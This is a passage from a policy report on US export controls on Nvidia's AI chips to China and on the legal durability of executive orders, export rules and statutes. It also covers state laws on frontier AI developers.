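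Most of the known sales came in the three months to 25 October. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026), a Bloomberg report, says that Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from its Hopper generation, which includes the H200, in that quarter. These sales made up about 2 per cent of the $107.6 billion in data-centre revenue that Nvidia reported for the quarter.

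Nvidia did not say how many chips that was. Reuters had reported a price of around $27,000 each at the turn of the year, which gives a rough figure:

$2.4 billion ÷ $27,000 = about 89,000 chips

That is about a tenth of the number BIS had approved for Nvidia and AMD together. Reuters also reported that several large Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s. These chips probably account for only part of the 89,000, and some of the rest may have gone to Hong Kong. A company running 10,000 H200s at 40 per cent of peak speed would need almost ten months to perform 10^26 operations.

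### Why Beijing held back purchases

The Chinese government did much to keep these numbers down. After Washington allowed H20 sales again, Chinese officials asked whether the chips were a security risk. Fortune (2025) connected their questions to American discussions of putting back doors and kill switches in Nvidia's products to combat smuggling. Nvidia denied that its chips had either. But the company later told investors that Beijing had restricted the sales and that it had been unable to sell its H20 stock.

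Chinese regulators also used antitrust law. In 2020 they had approved Nvidia's purchase of Mellanox, a maker of networking equipment, on conditions about how it would treat Chinese customers. On 15 September 2025 they published a preliminary finding that Nvidia had broken those conditions and discriminated unfairly by offering China degraded products, even though American export controls barred it from selling its best chips there.

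Beijing handled the H200 differently. In August, James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that Beijing considered imports case by case. ByteDance and Tencent received the first deliveries, but companies had to keep most of their allowance outside the mainland. *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*, from Tom's Hardware, says that these chips had to stay in Hong Kong, which did not have enough electricity for them. James put the allowance at up to 100,000 chips per company, more than the 75,000 in BIS's May records.

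Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, thinks Beijing would rather build demand for China's own chips than keep relying on better ones from Nvidia, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). The import licences fit that explanation, because they gave the leading developers some H200s for their most demanding work but left most of the market to Huawei and other Chinese suppliers.

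### Licensing in December 2026

Under the January 2026 rule, which is still in force, American companies can apply to sell H200-class chips to China, and BIS reviews each application. But Nvidia, the main supplier, announced in November that it had stopped shipping them, even though it still had customers with approved orders. Its sales forecast no longer includes any licensed Hopper chips for China.

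Nvidia disclosed this on 17 November, the day after BIS released the November 2026 rule, and was also under heavy political pressure. Jensen Huang, who had pushed hardest for the sales, had stepped down as chief executive the week before. Technopolis linked his departure partly to a relationship with the head of a firm under investigation for smuggling Nvidia's chips. Nvidia's board then set up a committee to oversee export controls and national security policy. Huang and Lutnick have agreed to testify before the Senate Banking Committee.

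Technopolis interpreted the halt as a decision to give up billions of dollars rather than keep testing Washington's patience. Beijing had already turned away most of the chips, which must have made that decision easier. The flow of H200s rose from zero to $2.4 billion a quarter, then fell back towards zero, while BIS's published policy stayed the same.

### The Affiliates Rule and the trade talks

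Before September 2025, a company on the Entity List, BIS's blacklist, could still buy American goods through a subsidiary that BIS had not listed. The Affiliates Rule extended the restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed ones. It covered companies well beyond China, including Nexperia, a Dutch maker of simple chips for cars and other products, whose Chinese owner, Wingtech, was on the list.

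The rule mattered more for ordinary components and chipmaking equipment than for the most powerful AI chips, because exporters already needed a licence to sell those chips to any company with a Chinese parent.

China responded on 9 October with much wider controls on rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets, electronics and weapons. Trump and President Xi Jinping met in South Korea three weeks later, and the two governments agreed to suspend both measures for a year. BIS suspended the Affiliates Rule on 10 November 2025, about six weeks after it took effect.

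A year later the Bureau of Industry and Security extended the suspension by two months, to 10 January 2027. It gave no reason and said it would consider public comments on the rule in future rulemaking. The short extension keeps the rule available as a threat while the two governments continue to negotiate, but it also requires exporters to be ready to check the ownership of thousands of customers at short notice.

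Representative Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said in July 2026 that Trump had turned export controls into "a bargaining chip". The Standard's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* reports that he also criticised the Commerce Department for adding no Chinese companies to an export control list since October, the longest gap in more than a decade.

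The exchange reduced the risk of a long rare earth shortage, which could have stopped American factories, including those that make weapons. But it also showed Beijing that retaliation could work, and gave Beijing influence over an American rule that BIS could legally have kept in place on its own. The administration had made a similar exchange in July 2025, when it allowed H20 sales to resume as part of the magnet deal.

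### The case for selling, and the replies

The administration argued that an older chip no longer needed as much protection. In January 2026 Kessler said export controls "should evolve with changes in technology". By the time the H200 reached China in any quantity, Nvidia had sold large numbers of its successor, Blackwell, and was starting to ship the next generation, Vera Rubin.

Opponents were more concerned with how the H200 compared with the chips China could make itself. Mast, the House committee's Republican chairman, warned in January that if Nvidia sold its chips freely to China, China would probably overtake the United States in AI. BIS's limits on volume partly meet this objection. But BIS approved hundreds of thousands of chips, and a developer can make up for slower chips by using more of them and more electricity.

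Huang's main argument was about technological influence. He said in April 2026 that giving up the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country". Software written for one company's chips is expensive to move to another's, so sales in China could keep developers there dependent on American technology. Nvidia made a similar point in its August filing, saying that its exclusion from China had helped competitors build their own base of developers and customers, which they could use to challenge Nvidia in other countries.

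Beijing's behaviour is the best evidence against the argument that selling more chips will make China dependent on American suppliers. Beijing admits only as many foreign chips as it wants and reserves the rest of the market for its own suppliers, so it will not become dependent because Washington approves more sales. Under that policy, the H200s add to China's supply without taking much business from Huawei. Nvidia could reply that American controls drove Beijing to this policy, and it does say in its filings that the licensing process encourages customers to look for other suppliers. That may well be true, but reopening sales in 2025 did not bring the old market back.

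Other opponents thought the United States was giving away leverage. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House's China committee, said the sales risked undercutting a strategic advantage Trump had won in his first term (Roy, *Nvidia H200 Chip Decision Subject of House China Panel Inquiry*, 2025). Two weeks after Trump's decision, Meeks and Senator Warren, who were worried about military uses, announced that they had invoked a statute to demand the administration's reasons (Office of Rep. Gregory Meeks, *House Foreign Affairs Ranking Member Meeks and Warren Invoke Power Under Statute*, 2025).

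Chris McGuire, a former US official, later responded to the licensing records by calling it "astonishing" that more than 30 per cent of the chips had gone to companies the Pentagon identifies as Chinese military companies. The records show that Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and BYD had approval for 272,000 chips, or 31 per cent of the chips approved, but they do not establish that these chips were "sent to China", as McGuire said. Inquisitr also noted that the Pentagon's list does not by itself prohibit chip sales, and that some of the buyers were added to it only after BIS had approved their licences.

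Every application rated the risk of diversion as "low". Mast said that Nvidia's applications named two firms, Maginfra and New Matrix, that he suspected of being fronts for smugglers. The New York Times had found their offices empty. Nvidia replied that its limited shipments were legal and authorised by BIS. Even if no chips were diverted, a risk rating that is the same for every application does little to help officials decide.

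Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at the research firm Bernstein, thought BIS had been reasonably careful because it had approved only about one chip in four. That share is weak evidence of care, because applications for many of the other chips may still have been pending in May. Nvidia's spokesman said the review had taken more than half a year and imposed strict conditions. But The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reported, citing three people with knowledge of the matter, that Kessler had pressed staff to speed up approvals. BIS says several agencies take part in its decisions.

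Tariff revenue was never a strong reason to allow the sales. The 25 per cent tariff, if applied to the full price of the chips, would have raised about $600 million for the government in Nvidia's best quarter. That is very little money to accept if the H200 threatens American security, and the government had little reason to restrict the chip if it poses no such threat.

### What the changes did to companies' plans

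The first reversal was the most expensive for Nvidia. After the April 2025 letter, it wrote off $4.5 billion for H20s it could no longer sell and materials it had agreed to buy. It also told investors that it had been unable to ship another $2.5 billion of H20s that quarter and expected to lose about $8 billion of sales in the next. Nvidia reported a gross margin of 60.5 per cent in the quarter of the write-off and 74.9 per cent a year later, and attributed the difference mainly to the write-off.

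AMD expected the letter to cost it up to $800 million. Both companies had designed chips to comply with the published rules, and BIS stopped the sales without changing those rules.

Policy also changed faster than the industry can adjust. Nvidia says it has sometimes waited more than 12 months for supplies and often places orders it cannot cancel. The government stopped the H20, promised licences for it three months later, and allowed the H200 five months after that. Policy could easily change before a chip Nvidia had ordered was finished.

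Nvidia also took a smaller write-off on the H200, of $0.4 billion, in the first half of its 2027 financial year (to July 2026) because demand had fallen. It had US licences for some sales, and the main obstacle was the Chinese government. Since either government could stop a sale, US permission was not enough to justify making the chips.

Nvidia responded by assuming no revenue from AI computing products for Chinese data centres in the forecast it gave investors in February 2026, the month it received its first H200 licence. It could do without this revenue because demand elsewhere was growing fast. Its total revenue more than doubled in the year to October 2026.

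Chinese buyers had more to lose from the uncertainty, because they needed the chips. A company that designed a data centre around the H20 in early 2025 could not get more of them after April. When the US government relented in the summer, the Chinese government told the company to be wary of the chips. Chinese chips were slower, but the US government could not cut off their supply with a letter.

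Chinese companies could also get computing power by renting it, which was often legal until November 2026. Technopolis reported that every leading Chinese model showed signs of having been trained on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which BIS had never allowed American companies to sell to China. Dan Fisher-Owens, an export-control lawyer, said the training may have taken place in data centres outside China.

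## What it takes to undo an order, a rule or a law, and how often it happens

A new administration usually needs many months, and sometimes years, to undo its predecessor's regulations. It has to consult the public, explain the change and defend that explanation in court. Very little of this applied to the controls on frontier AI. The reporting duty depended on an executive order, which a president can revoke without giving a reason. The chip controls came under the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA), which exempts export rules from most of the usual procedure and gives opponents few grounds to challenge them in court.

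### The obstacles to repealing an ordinary rule

The Administrative Procedure Act (APA) of 1946 governs most federal rules. As Bowers and Sheffner explain in *Agency Rescissions of Legislative Rules* (2021), the act generally requires notice and public comment before an agency makes a rule with the force of law. Its definition of rulemaking includes repeal, so an agency has to go through the same steps to remove a rule.

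An agency that repeals a rule has to give reasons that will satisfy a judge. In 1981 officials under President Ronald Reagan scrapped a rule that would have required new cars to have airbags or automatic seat belts. Insurers sued, and in *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court held that judges should examine a repeal as closely as they would a new rule. The agency had decided that automatic belts would do little good, but it had not explained why it didn't simply require airbags. It had to reconsider, and in 1984 the Transportation Department issued a new version of the rule.

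In *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2009), the Supreme Court made it easier for agencies to defend changes of policy. Under the test, which *Tired of Winning* (Davis Noll, 2021) quotes, the statute must allow the new policy, and the agency must have good reasons for it and believe it is better than the old one. The agency does not have to prove that those reasons are stronger than the reasons for the old policy. But it must take account of the facts behind the old policy and of people who have organised their affairs around it.

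Trump's first administration failed this test when it tried to end Deferred Action for Childhood Arrivals (DACA), a programme that protects some immigrants who arrived as children from deportation. Some 700,000 people had used it, according to the syllabus of the Supreme Court's *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of University of California* (2020). The administration announced the end of DACA in September 2017. SCOTUSblog's *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of the University of California* records that the court ruled against the administration in June 2020, seven months before it left office. By five votes to four, the court held that the decision was "arbitrary and capricious", the APA's term for an action without adequate reasons. Everyone accepted that the department could end DACA, but it had not considered keeping the protection from deportation while dropping the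 work permits that came with it, and it had given too little consideration to people who relied on the programme.

DACA began as a Department of Homeland Security memo, issued without public comment. Even so, the department had to justify ending it more carefully than BIS had to justify ending a worldwide licensing rule of more than 200 pages.

Congress can make a rule even harder to repeal by writing special repeal procedures into a statute or by forbidding an agency to spend money on the repeal, according to the Hobnob Blog summary of Bowers and Sheffner's report.

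### What ECRA leaves out

Section 4821 of Title 50 of the U.S. Code exempts "the functions exercised" under the Export Control Reform Act from the Administrative Procedure Act's provisions on rulemaking and judicial review, with only two exceptions, both concerning penalties. The Bureau of Industry and Security therefore does not have to invite comments on a rule, delay its start or convince a judge that the bureau's reasons are adequate.

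The section requires the president to notify one Senate committee and one House committee before amending the export regulations, and to explain why. The committees cannot veto the change, and the duty covers only amendments. BIS did not alter the text of the AI Diffusion Rule in May 2025, so on a literal reading its announcement did not require notice.

The Bureau of Industry and Security uses the exemption freely. When it extended the suspension of the Affiliates Rule in November 2026, it cited the Export Control Reform Act and said it had not considered the public's comments on the rule, even though it had published the rule 13 months earlier. An agency without the exemption would probably lose in court if it ignored comments this way.

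Companies can still challenge the Bureau of Industry and Security on narrow grounds, as the D.C. Circuit's *Changji Esquel Textile Co. Ltd. v. Raimondo* (2022) shows. In 2020 the Commerce Department, the bureau's parent, put Changji, which runs a spinning mill in Xinjiang, China, on the Entity List over forced labour. The company denied the accusation and sued. Because the Export Control Reform Act blocks review under the Administrative Procedure Act, Changji had to argue that the department had acted *ultra vires*, or beyond its legal powers. The appeals court had earlier called such a claim "essentially a Hail Mary pass", a desperate long throw at the end of an American football game.

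To win, a plaintiff has to show that Congress ruled out judicial review only by implication and that no other procedure is available. It must also show that the agency plainly exceeded its powers and broke a specific prohibition that was "clear and mandatory". An ordinary mistake in reading the statute is not enough. Changji pointed out that the part of ECRA about the Entity List refers to weapons, terrorism and similar threats but not to human rights. The court ruled against it, saying that another clause lets the department take any other lawful action necessary to carry out the act, whose aims include protecting human rights. It added that judges owe the executive extra deference on foreign policy and national security.

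The court also questioned whether an agency acts *ultra vires* when it breaks its own regulations. This matters for the AI Diffusion Rule because the obvious complaint after May 2025 was that BIS was disregarding its own rule.

Chinese companies have done better against other departments. In 2021 the phone maker Xiaomi persuaded a judge to block the Pentagon from listing it as a company linked to the Chinese military. Xiaomi could use the APA to attack the Pentagon's reasons. *Contrary to National Security*, an article in a Columbia University law journal, contrasts Xiaomi's case with those of companies on the Entity List, which cannot rely on the APA and have struggled to win with other arguments.

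The DPA, the statute behind the reporting duty, has a narrower exemption. The DPA generally requires at least 30 days of public comment on a regulation and does not exclude judicial review under the APA. If BIS had finished its rule requiring regular reports from AI developers, that rule would probably have been harder for the Trump administration to repeal than the much more ambitious AI Diffusion Rule.

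| | Executive order | Ordinary rule | Export rule under ECRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public comment before repeal | None | Usually required | None |
| Reasons | None required | Must satisfy a court if somebody sues | Explanation to two committees before an amendment |
| Review by judges | Very limited | Whether the agency followed the law and gave adequate reasons | Plain violations of the statute, and constitutional claims |

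### Why judges seldom review a decision not to enforce

BIS had a second protection against court review in May 2025 because it had only announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. The main precedent is the Supreme Court's *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985). Prisoners sentenced to die by lethal injection had asked the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to stop states from using drugs it had not approved for executions. The FDA declined, and the court refused to review its decision.

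The court gave several reasons for presuming that courts cannot review such decisions. An agency can judge better than a court whether a case is worth its limited staff and whether it is likely to win. Inaction also usually involves no force against anyone's liberty or property. Prosecutors have similarly long been free to drop cases.

These reasons fit a single case better than a policy covering every exporter in the country. BIS had rejected the AI Diffusion Rule altogether, rather than saving its staff for more important violations of it. The court noted in a footnote that the presumption might not protect a general policy so extreme that the agency had abandoned its legal responsibilities. Justice William Brennan, who agreed with the decision, listed other situations that it left open, including one in which an agency refuses to enforce a regulation "lawfully promulgated and still in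 effect". That closely describes BIS's position from May 2025 to November 2026.

Justice Thurgood Marshall would have gone further by having judges review refusals to enforce as they review other agency actions, while giving agencies wide latitude over how to spend their resources. His approach would have let judges examine a blanket policy like BIS's without supervising every decision to drop a case.

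In the DACA case, the government relied on *Heckler* and lost on that point because DACA gave people benefits as well as protecting them from enforcement. ECRA exempts export controls from all of the APA's review provisions, so the exceptions to *Heckler* are of little use against BIS's announcement. Without that exemption, the DACA ruling would have given an opponent a respectable argument under the APA.

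### Who could have sued

A federal court will hear a case only if the plaintiff has suffered a concrete injury that the court could remedy. This rules out most people who wanted to keep the controls. Revoking the reporting duty relieved developers of a burden, and the reports had been confidential, so outsiders could not claim to have lost access to them. The APA also does not cover the president's own decisions, so a successful challenge to the revocation was almost impossible.

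The end of the AI Diffusion Rule benefited exporters and most foreign buyers. A data-centre company in one of the 18 favoured countries might have shown an injury, since it lost an advantage over competitors in places such as Malaysia. But it would also have had to show that BIS had clearly broken a requirement in ECRA. The act sets broad goals and leaves the choice of controls largely to the government. An organisation worried about stolen model weights would have struggled even to show an injury, because a general danger to the public does not count as one.

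Nvidia and AMD had the clearest injury when BIS restricted their China chips in April 2025. If they had sued, they would have faced the same legal test as Changji. They also needed licences from BIS, which gave them good reason to lobby instead. FedEx did sue over its liability for carrying packages that broke export rules, and it lost in the same appeals court a few days before Changji did.

Members of Congress generally cannot sue an agency for failing to carry out a law, so Senator Warren's request to GAO was one of the few practical options. GAO based its answer on the Congressional Review Act, which applies even to rules that are exempt from notice and comment (Department of Transportation, 2025). Once GAO found that the announcement was a rule, Congress could have tried to strike it down, but in practice it would have needed enough votes to override Trump's veto.

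The Congressional Review Act works much better for a president who wants to get rid of a predecessor's rules. Ballotpedia's *Congressional Review Act* counts 42 repeals under the act by December 2025. Trump was president for 38 of them, including 22 in his second term. Congress could have used the act against the AI Diffusion Rule in early 2025, and BIS would not have had to write a repeal. But the act forbids an agency to reissue a repealed rule in substantially the same form unless Congress passes a new law, so a resolution might have put the November 2026 rule in legal doubt. The administration left the repeal to BIS and so remained free to bring back any parts of the rule it wanted.

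### If the AI Diffusion Rule had been an ordinary rule

Suppose that the rule had been in place on 20 January 2025, with the same compliance date, but that ECRA contained no exemption. The new administration would have had to take at least these steps:

| Step | Fast repeal, days | Slower repeal, days |
|---|---|---|
| Draft a proposal, with reasons and an estimate of costs and benefits | 60 | 120 |
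| White House review of the proposal | 30 | 90 |
| Public comment | 30 | 60 |
| Answer the comments and write the final rule | 60 | 180 |
| White House review of the final rule | 30 | 90 |
| Wait before the repeal takes effect | 60 | 60 |
| Total | 270 | 600 |

Only the last wait is a fixed legal minimum. A major rule takes effect at least 60 days after publication, according to ACUS's *Congressional Review of Agency Rulemaking*, a guide from the federal body that studies how agencies work. An agency can avoid that wait if it has "good cause" to skip public comment, but courts interpret the exception narrowly. White House reviews normally take up to 90 days. The drafting times are assumptions, and many agencies take longer.

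A fast repeal would have taken effect on 17 October 2025 and a slower one on 12 September 2026, both after companies' compliance date of 15 May 2025. The administration could have tried to postpone that date, but courts require a postponement to have its own legal basis and its own reasons. Davis Noll describes two cases from 2017. In one, an appeals court held that the Environmental Protection Agency had no inherent power to suspend a finished rule while reconsidering it. In the other, a court rejected the Bureau of Land Management's delay of some compliance dates because the bureau had ignored the benefits the public would lose.

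Companies would therefore probably have had to follow the rule for at least five months. During that time, American cloud companies would have applied for advance approval and planned new data centres around the rule's quotas. Some might have wanted to keep the rule, since approved operators could build where their competitors could not. Their investments would have counted as reliance on the rule, and the administration would have had to explain why it was undoing the rule despite those investments.

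It would also have had to address the concern about smuggling that motivated the original rule, which the complaints in the May 2025 announcement did not address. A careful agency could have argued that better inspections would work as well as country limits. A court might well have accepted that argument under the *Fox* test, but the litigation could have taken years. The DACA case took two years and nine months from the announcement that the program would end to the Supreme Court's decision.

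An ordinary agency could also have announced non-enforcement, but at more legal risk, because a plaintiff could have used the exceptions in *Heckler*. BIS stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule 113 days after Trump took office and took another 555 days to repeal it. The total, 668 days, is longer than the slower repeal in the table. Once BIS had given companies relief, it was under little pressure to repeal the rule, whereas companies regulated by an ordinary agency would have been complying with its rule until the repeal.

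The comparison is flawed because the exemption also helped Biden's officials. Without it, they would probably have had to publish a proposal and wait for comments, as they did with the reporting rule, and could not have put the AI Diffusion Rule into effect five days before leaving office. They might have tried to use the APA's own exemption for "military or foreign affairs functions", but it does not prevent judicial review. A slower procedure might have protected the rule only if they had started much earlier.

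### How long executive orders last

Most executive orders survive the president who signed them. *To Revoke or Not Revoke* (Thrower, 2017) studied how long orders issued between 1937 and 2013 lasted, and found that later presidents were more likely to revoke those they disagreed with. *Executive action that lasts* (Lowande and Poznansky, 2024) repeated the analysis with corrected records and extended it to January 2021, covering nearly 6,500 orders in total.

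Presidents had never revoked 74 per cent of the orders in the study, which excluded ceremonial ones such as those closing offices for a holiday. An order had an 11 per cent chance of being revoked during the next presidential term. That chance was about 4.5 percentage points higher if the next president came from the other party, and about three points higher if the issuing president's party controlled Congress at the time of the order.

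The Republican platform had promised to repeal Executive Order 14110, so its chance of surviving was lower than these figures suggest. Biden signed it while Republicans controlled the House, so only the change of party counted against it, and the figures imply a good chance of survival. But the average includes many orders that nobody disliked. The totals also include many routine revocations. Presidents of the signer's party made most revocations, and 29 per cent of revoked orders were cancelled by the president who signed them. In 1986 Reagan cancelled more than 360 obsolete orders at once.

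Lowande and Poznansky found that presidents revoked 21 per cent of orders that directly sold, moved or assigned government property or staff, compared with 30 per cent of other orders. After allowing for political conditions, the chance of revocation during the next term was about 6.6 percentage points lower for the first group. Declassified documents cannot become secret again, so a future president gains little by cancelling the order that released them.

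When a duty to send reports ends, the reports stop and almost nothing is left behind. The institute that became CAISI had staff, premises and agreements with developers, and the administration chose to use them. The same reasoning suggests that relaxing a chip control is harder to reverse than tightening one, because BIS can approve a licence the day after refusing it but cannot recall an H200 that is already running in Beijing.

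These results depend on some rough sorting. A computer classified 63 per cent of the orders by searching for certain phrases, although people who coded orders independently agreed 89 per cent of the time. The study also counted only formal revocations, so an order that officials ignored but never revoked would count as having survived.

Trump's second term may have made the older averages out of date. *Between Two Fires*, a study of how long executive orders last, reports that George W. Bush revoked 25 of Bill Clinton's orders in his first year. Barack Obama revoked nine of Bush's orders in 2009, and Trump revoked 11 of Obama's when he took office in 2017. On 20 January 2025, Trump revoked 78 of Biden's orders and memoranda in a single order. If future presidents do the same, the expected life of a disputed order will be much shorter than the older averages.

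### Agencies, programmes and laws

Lewis (2002) found that about 62 per cent of the US government agencies created between 1946 and 1997 had ended by the close of that period. Political scientists had once assumed that agencies almost never end. Changes in political control were an important cause. Agencies created by executive action generally ended sooner than those created by statute, because a president or department head can close them without a vote in Congress.

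The US AI Safety Institute belonged to the more vulnerable group because the Commerce Department set it up without a statute. Its survival is consistent with the pattern, which describes averages. But legal form is only part of the reason that bodies created by executive action tend to have shorter lives. Many are commissions or task forces that officials expect to close once they deliver a report.

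Statutory programmes are also vulnerable. Berry, Burden and Howell (2010) followed federal domestic programmes established from 1971 to 2003 and found that Congress regularly cut, reshaped or ended them. A programme was at greater risk when the parties' strength in Congress had shifted since it was created. Ragusa (2010) studied repeals of landmark laws between 1951 and 2006, following each law from its enactment to see when a later Congress undid it. Neither study compared a statute with an executive order on the same subject, so they cannot show how much protection a statute would have given the reporting duty.

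Maltzman and Shipan (2008), cited by Lowande and Poznansky, argued that later majorities are more likely to revisit laws that were complex or divisive when Congress passed them. By that argument, a detailed and disputed AI statute would have been more vulnerable on both counts.

### How reversals fare in court

Earlier studies found that federal agencies won about 70 per cent of legal challenges. Davis Noll found that Trump's first administration won only 23 per cent. The lower figure comes from the Institute for Policy Integrity, a research centre at New York University that tracked lawsuits over regulations, guidance and agency memos. *Cases & Legislation* has a version of the institute's count that reflects some later appeals, with 57 wins and 188 losses. Brookings' *Examining some of Trump’s deregulation efforts* gives 58 wins and 200 losses. The institute combined several lawsuits over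 the same action into one entry and left out lawsuits over executive orders that took effect without further agency action.

The administration lost most often because an agency had done something its statute did not allow. But Bloomberg Law also attributes 78 losses to a missing or inadequate explanation and 26 to notice-and-comment failures. ECRA exempts BIS from both requirements, so many of the arguments that defeated other agencies would not have worked against BIS.

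The administration won more often before judges appointed by Republican presidents, but still far less often than the usual 70 per cent, so biased judges do not explain its low success rate. Agencies learned little from early defeats, and Davis Noll found that they kept losing over skipped procedures throughout the term. The institute counted a case as a loss if the agency withdrew its policy after being sued, which made the record look worse than one based only on judgments.

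Counting only lawsuits also exaggerates how often courts stop the government. Dimenstein, Goodson and Szeto, in *Analyzing Major Rules in the Courts*, started instead with all 1,870 major rules that agencies issued from 1996 to the end of Trump's first term. Opponents challenged only 397 of them. Courts decided cases on 320 and fully upheld 49 per cent, which leaves about 163 rules that lost at least in part:

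163 ÷ 1,870 = about 9 per cent

The risk varied widely by agency and administration. Opponents challenged 76 per cent of the Environmental Protection Agency's major rules, but only 18 per cent of those from the Department of Health and Human Services. Courts fully upheld 63 per cent of the challenged rules from Clinton's administration and 31 per cent of those from Trump's. The 31 per cent is higher than the institute's 23 per cent partly because it covers only major rules, not guidance or memos.

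*In First Year, Trump Lost Most Cases But Often Won Appeals* (Bayles, 2026) reviews more than 400 lawsuits from Trump's second term for the legal news service Law360. The administration lost nearly twice as often as it won, but did better on appeal. The review covers lawsuits of all kinds, so it does not give a success rate for repeals.

| Study | What it counted | Result for the government |
|---|---|---|
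| Earlier studies cited by Davis Noll | Challenges to agency actions over several decades | Won about 70 per cent |
| Davis Noll | Challenges to agency policies, 2017–2021 | Won 23 per cent |
| Dimenstein and colleagues | 320 challenged major rules with a court decision, 1996–2021 | 49 per cent fully upheld |
| Bayles | More than 400 lawsuits, 2025 | Lost nearly twice as often as it won |

### Popular measures and durable forms

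These records are hard to use for comparing legal forms, mainly because politicians choose the form. A measure with broad support has a good chance of getting through Congress. Presidents often sign an order because they cannot get a statute, so orders include many policies that had powerful opponents from the start. Even if the two forms offered the same legal protection, statutes would probably last longer.

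The reporting duty shows how hard it is to separate the two effects. Congress had not written it into law by January 2025, and some members objected to the use of the DPA. If there was no majority for the duty, its weakness was political as well as legal. Had it been a statute, a later majority that would not have passed it might still have been unable to repeal it, because most bills need 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, a tactic for delaying a vote indefinitely. That protection comes from the legal form itself, and none of these studies measures its separate effect.

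To isolate the effect of legal form on how long a policy lasts, researchers would need to follow similar policies with similar support, some in statutes and some in orders or rules, through the same change of government. They would also need to record when each policy stopped working, because officials can leave a statute unenforced, just as BIS left the AI Diffusion Rule unenforced.

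## Whether statutes held better

Events in 2025 and 2026 allow a few rough comparisons between orders and statutes. None fully separates the effect of legal form from other differences, but in several cases a law on a closely related subject went through the same change of president as the reporting duty and the chip rules.

### An order that Trump kept and Congress made law

In August 2023, less than three months before he created the reporting duty, Biden signed Executive Order 14105, directing the Treasury to restrict American investment in Chinese companies working on AI, advanced chips and quantum computing. Steptoe explains that the order relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets a president control foreign transactions after declaring a national emergency. The Treasury's regulations took effect on 2 January 2025. They prohibit Americans from investing in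 a Chinese developer of an AI system trained with more than 10^25 operations, and require them to notify the Treasury if the figure is between 10^23 and 10^25. Stricter rules apply to systems for military or surveillance use.

On 20 January 2025 the reporting duty and the investment controls each depended on an executive order that Trump could revoke. He cancelled the reporting duty and kept the investment controls, so legal form cannot explain the difference. The Treasury had finished its regulations for the investment controls, while BIS had not finished its own for the reporting duty, but finished regulations would not have stopped Trump from revoking the order behind them. The aims of the two programmes mattered more. The reporting duty burdened American developers, while the investment controls burdened American investors in order to weaken Chinese competitors. In February 2025 Trump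 ordered a review of whether the investment controls went far enough.

Congress wrote the outbound investment programme into law through the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security (COINS) Act, part of the defence act for fiscal 2026, which Trump signed on 18 December 2025. HSF Kramer (2026) notes that the COINS Act gave the programme express statutory authority but changed nothing immediately. The controls had already survived eleven months of Trump's presidency under an executive order alone, so they had not depended on a statute to survive.

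The act makes the programme harder for a later president to end, because revoking an order or letting an emergency lapse would no longer be enough. It also requires the Treasury to issue new regulations by 13 March 2027. Steptoe says the act still leaves the executive significant latitude over the details.

So far the Treasury has used that latitude to tighten the controls. A proposal of 22 October 2026 would bar Americans from investing in Chinese companies that develop any AI system, according to WilmerHale's *Treasury Proposes Major Expansion of Outbound Investment Rules* (2026). Wiseman and Tang's *US Treasury proposes a rule to crack down on high-tech investments* (2026) reports that the rule would apply to investments above $50,000, exclude many financial investments such as stock purchases, and extend to Russia, Iran, North Korea and Cuba. The public can comment until 7 December. Rhodium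 Group's *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls* calls the prohibitions uncharacteristically broad for an administration that has mostly taken a laissez-faire approach to technology controls.

The controls have lasted and grown, but nobody in power has tried to end them since Congress acted, so they are better evidence of what this administration wanted than of how well a statute resists reversal.

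### State laws on frontier developers

California and New York have passed laws much closer to Biden's reporting duty. Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 on 29 September 2025. It covers developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold Biden used. Its heaviest duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, after legislators agreed to align it with California's law. In the process they cut the maximum fine for repeated violations from $30 million to $3 million.

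| | Reporting duty, 2023–2025 | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Until 20 January 2025 | Since 1 January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 |
| Earliest information | Plans for training | Safety framework, then a report by each model's release | Similar to California |
| Test results | Sent to BIS | Published in summary | Published in summary |
| Serious safety incidents | No separate duty | Report to the state within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | Report to the state within 72 hours |
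| Large computing clusters | Reported | Not covered | Not covered |
| Main audience | Federal officials, in confidence | The public and state officials | The public and state officials |
| Maximum fine | $10,000, with up to a year in prison | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |

The public learns much more from California's law than it did from the reporting duty, because large developers have to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. But governments get less advance notice of new models. BIS had wanted to hear about large training runs months ahead, while California lets a company wait until a model is ready for release before disclosing it. The state gets some earlier warning, since large developers also send it summaries of the risks from models they use internally, normally every three months.

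A president cannot revoke a state law, but Congress can override one by passing a federal law on the same subject, which is called pre-emption. Republicans have tried this several times. In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws as part of a large tax and spending bill, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. In November 2025 Republican leaders were again promoting pre-emption, as Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*. Congress left it out of the defence act.

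Trump then acted alone, signing Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. The order created a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws. In it, Trump also threatened to withhold some federal broadband money and asked the Federal Communications Commission and the Federal Trade Commission to consider measures that might override state rules. The order could not repeal the state laws, though it could make them more expensive for states to defend.

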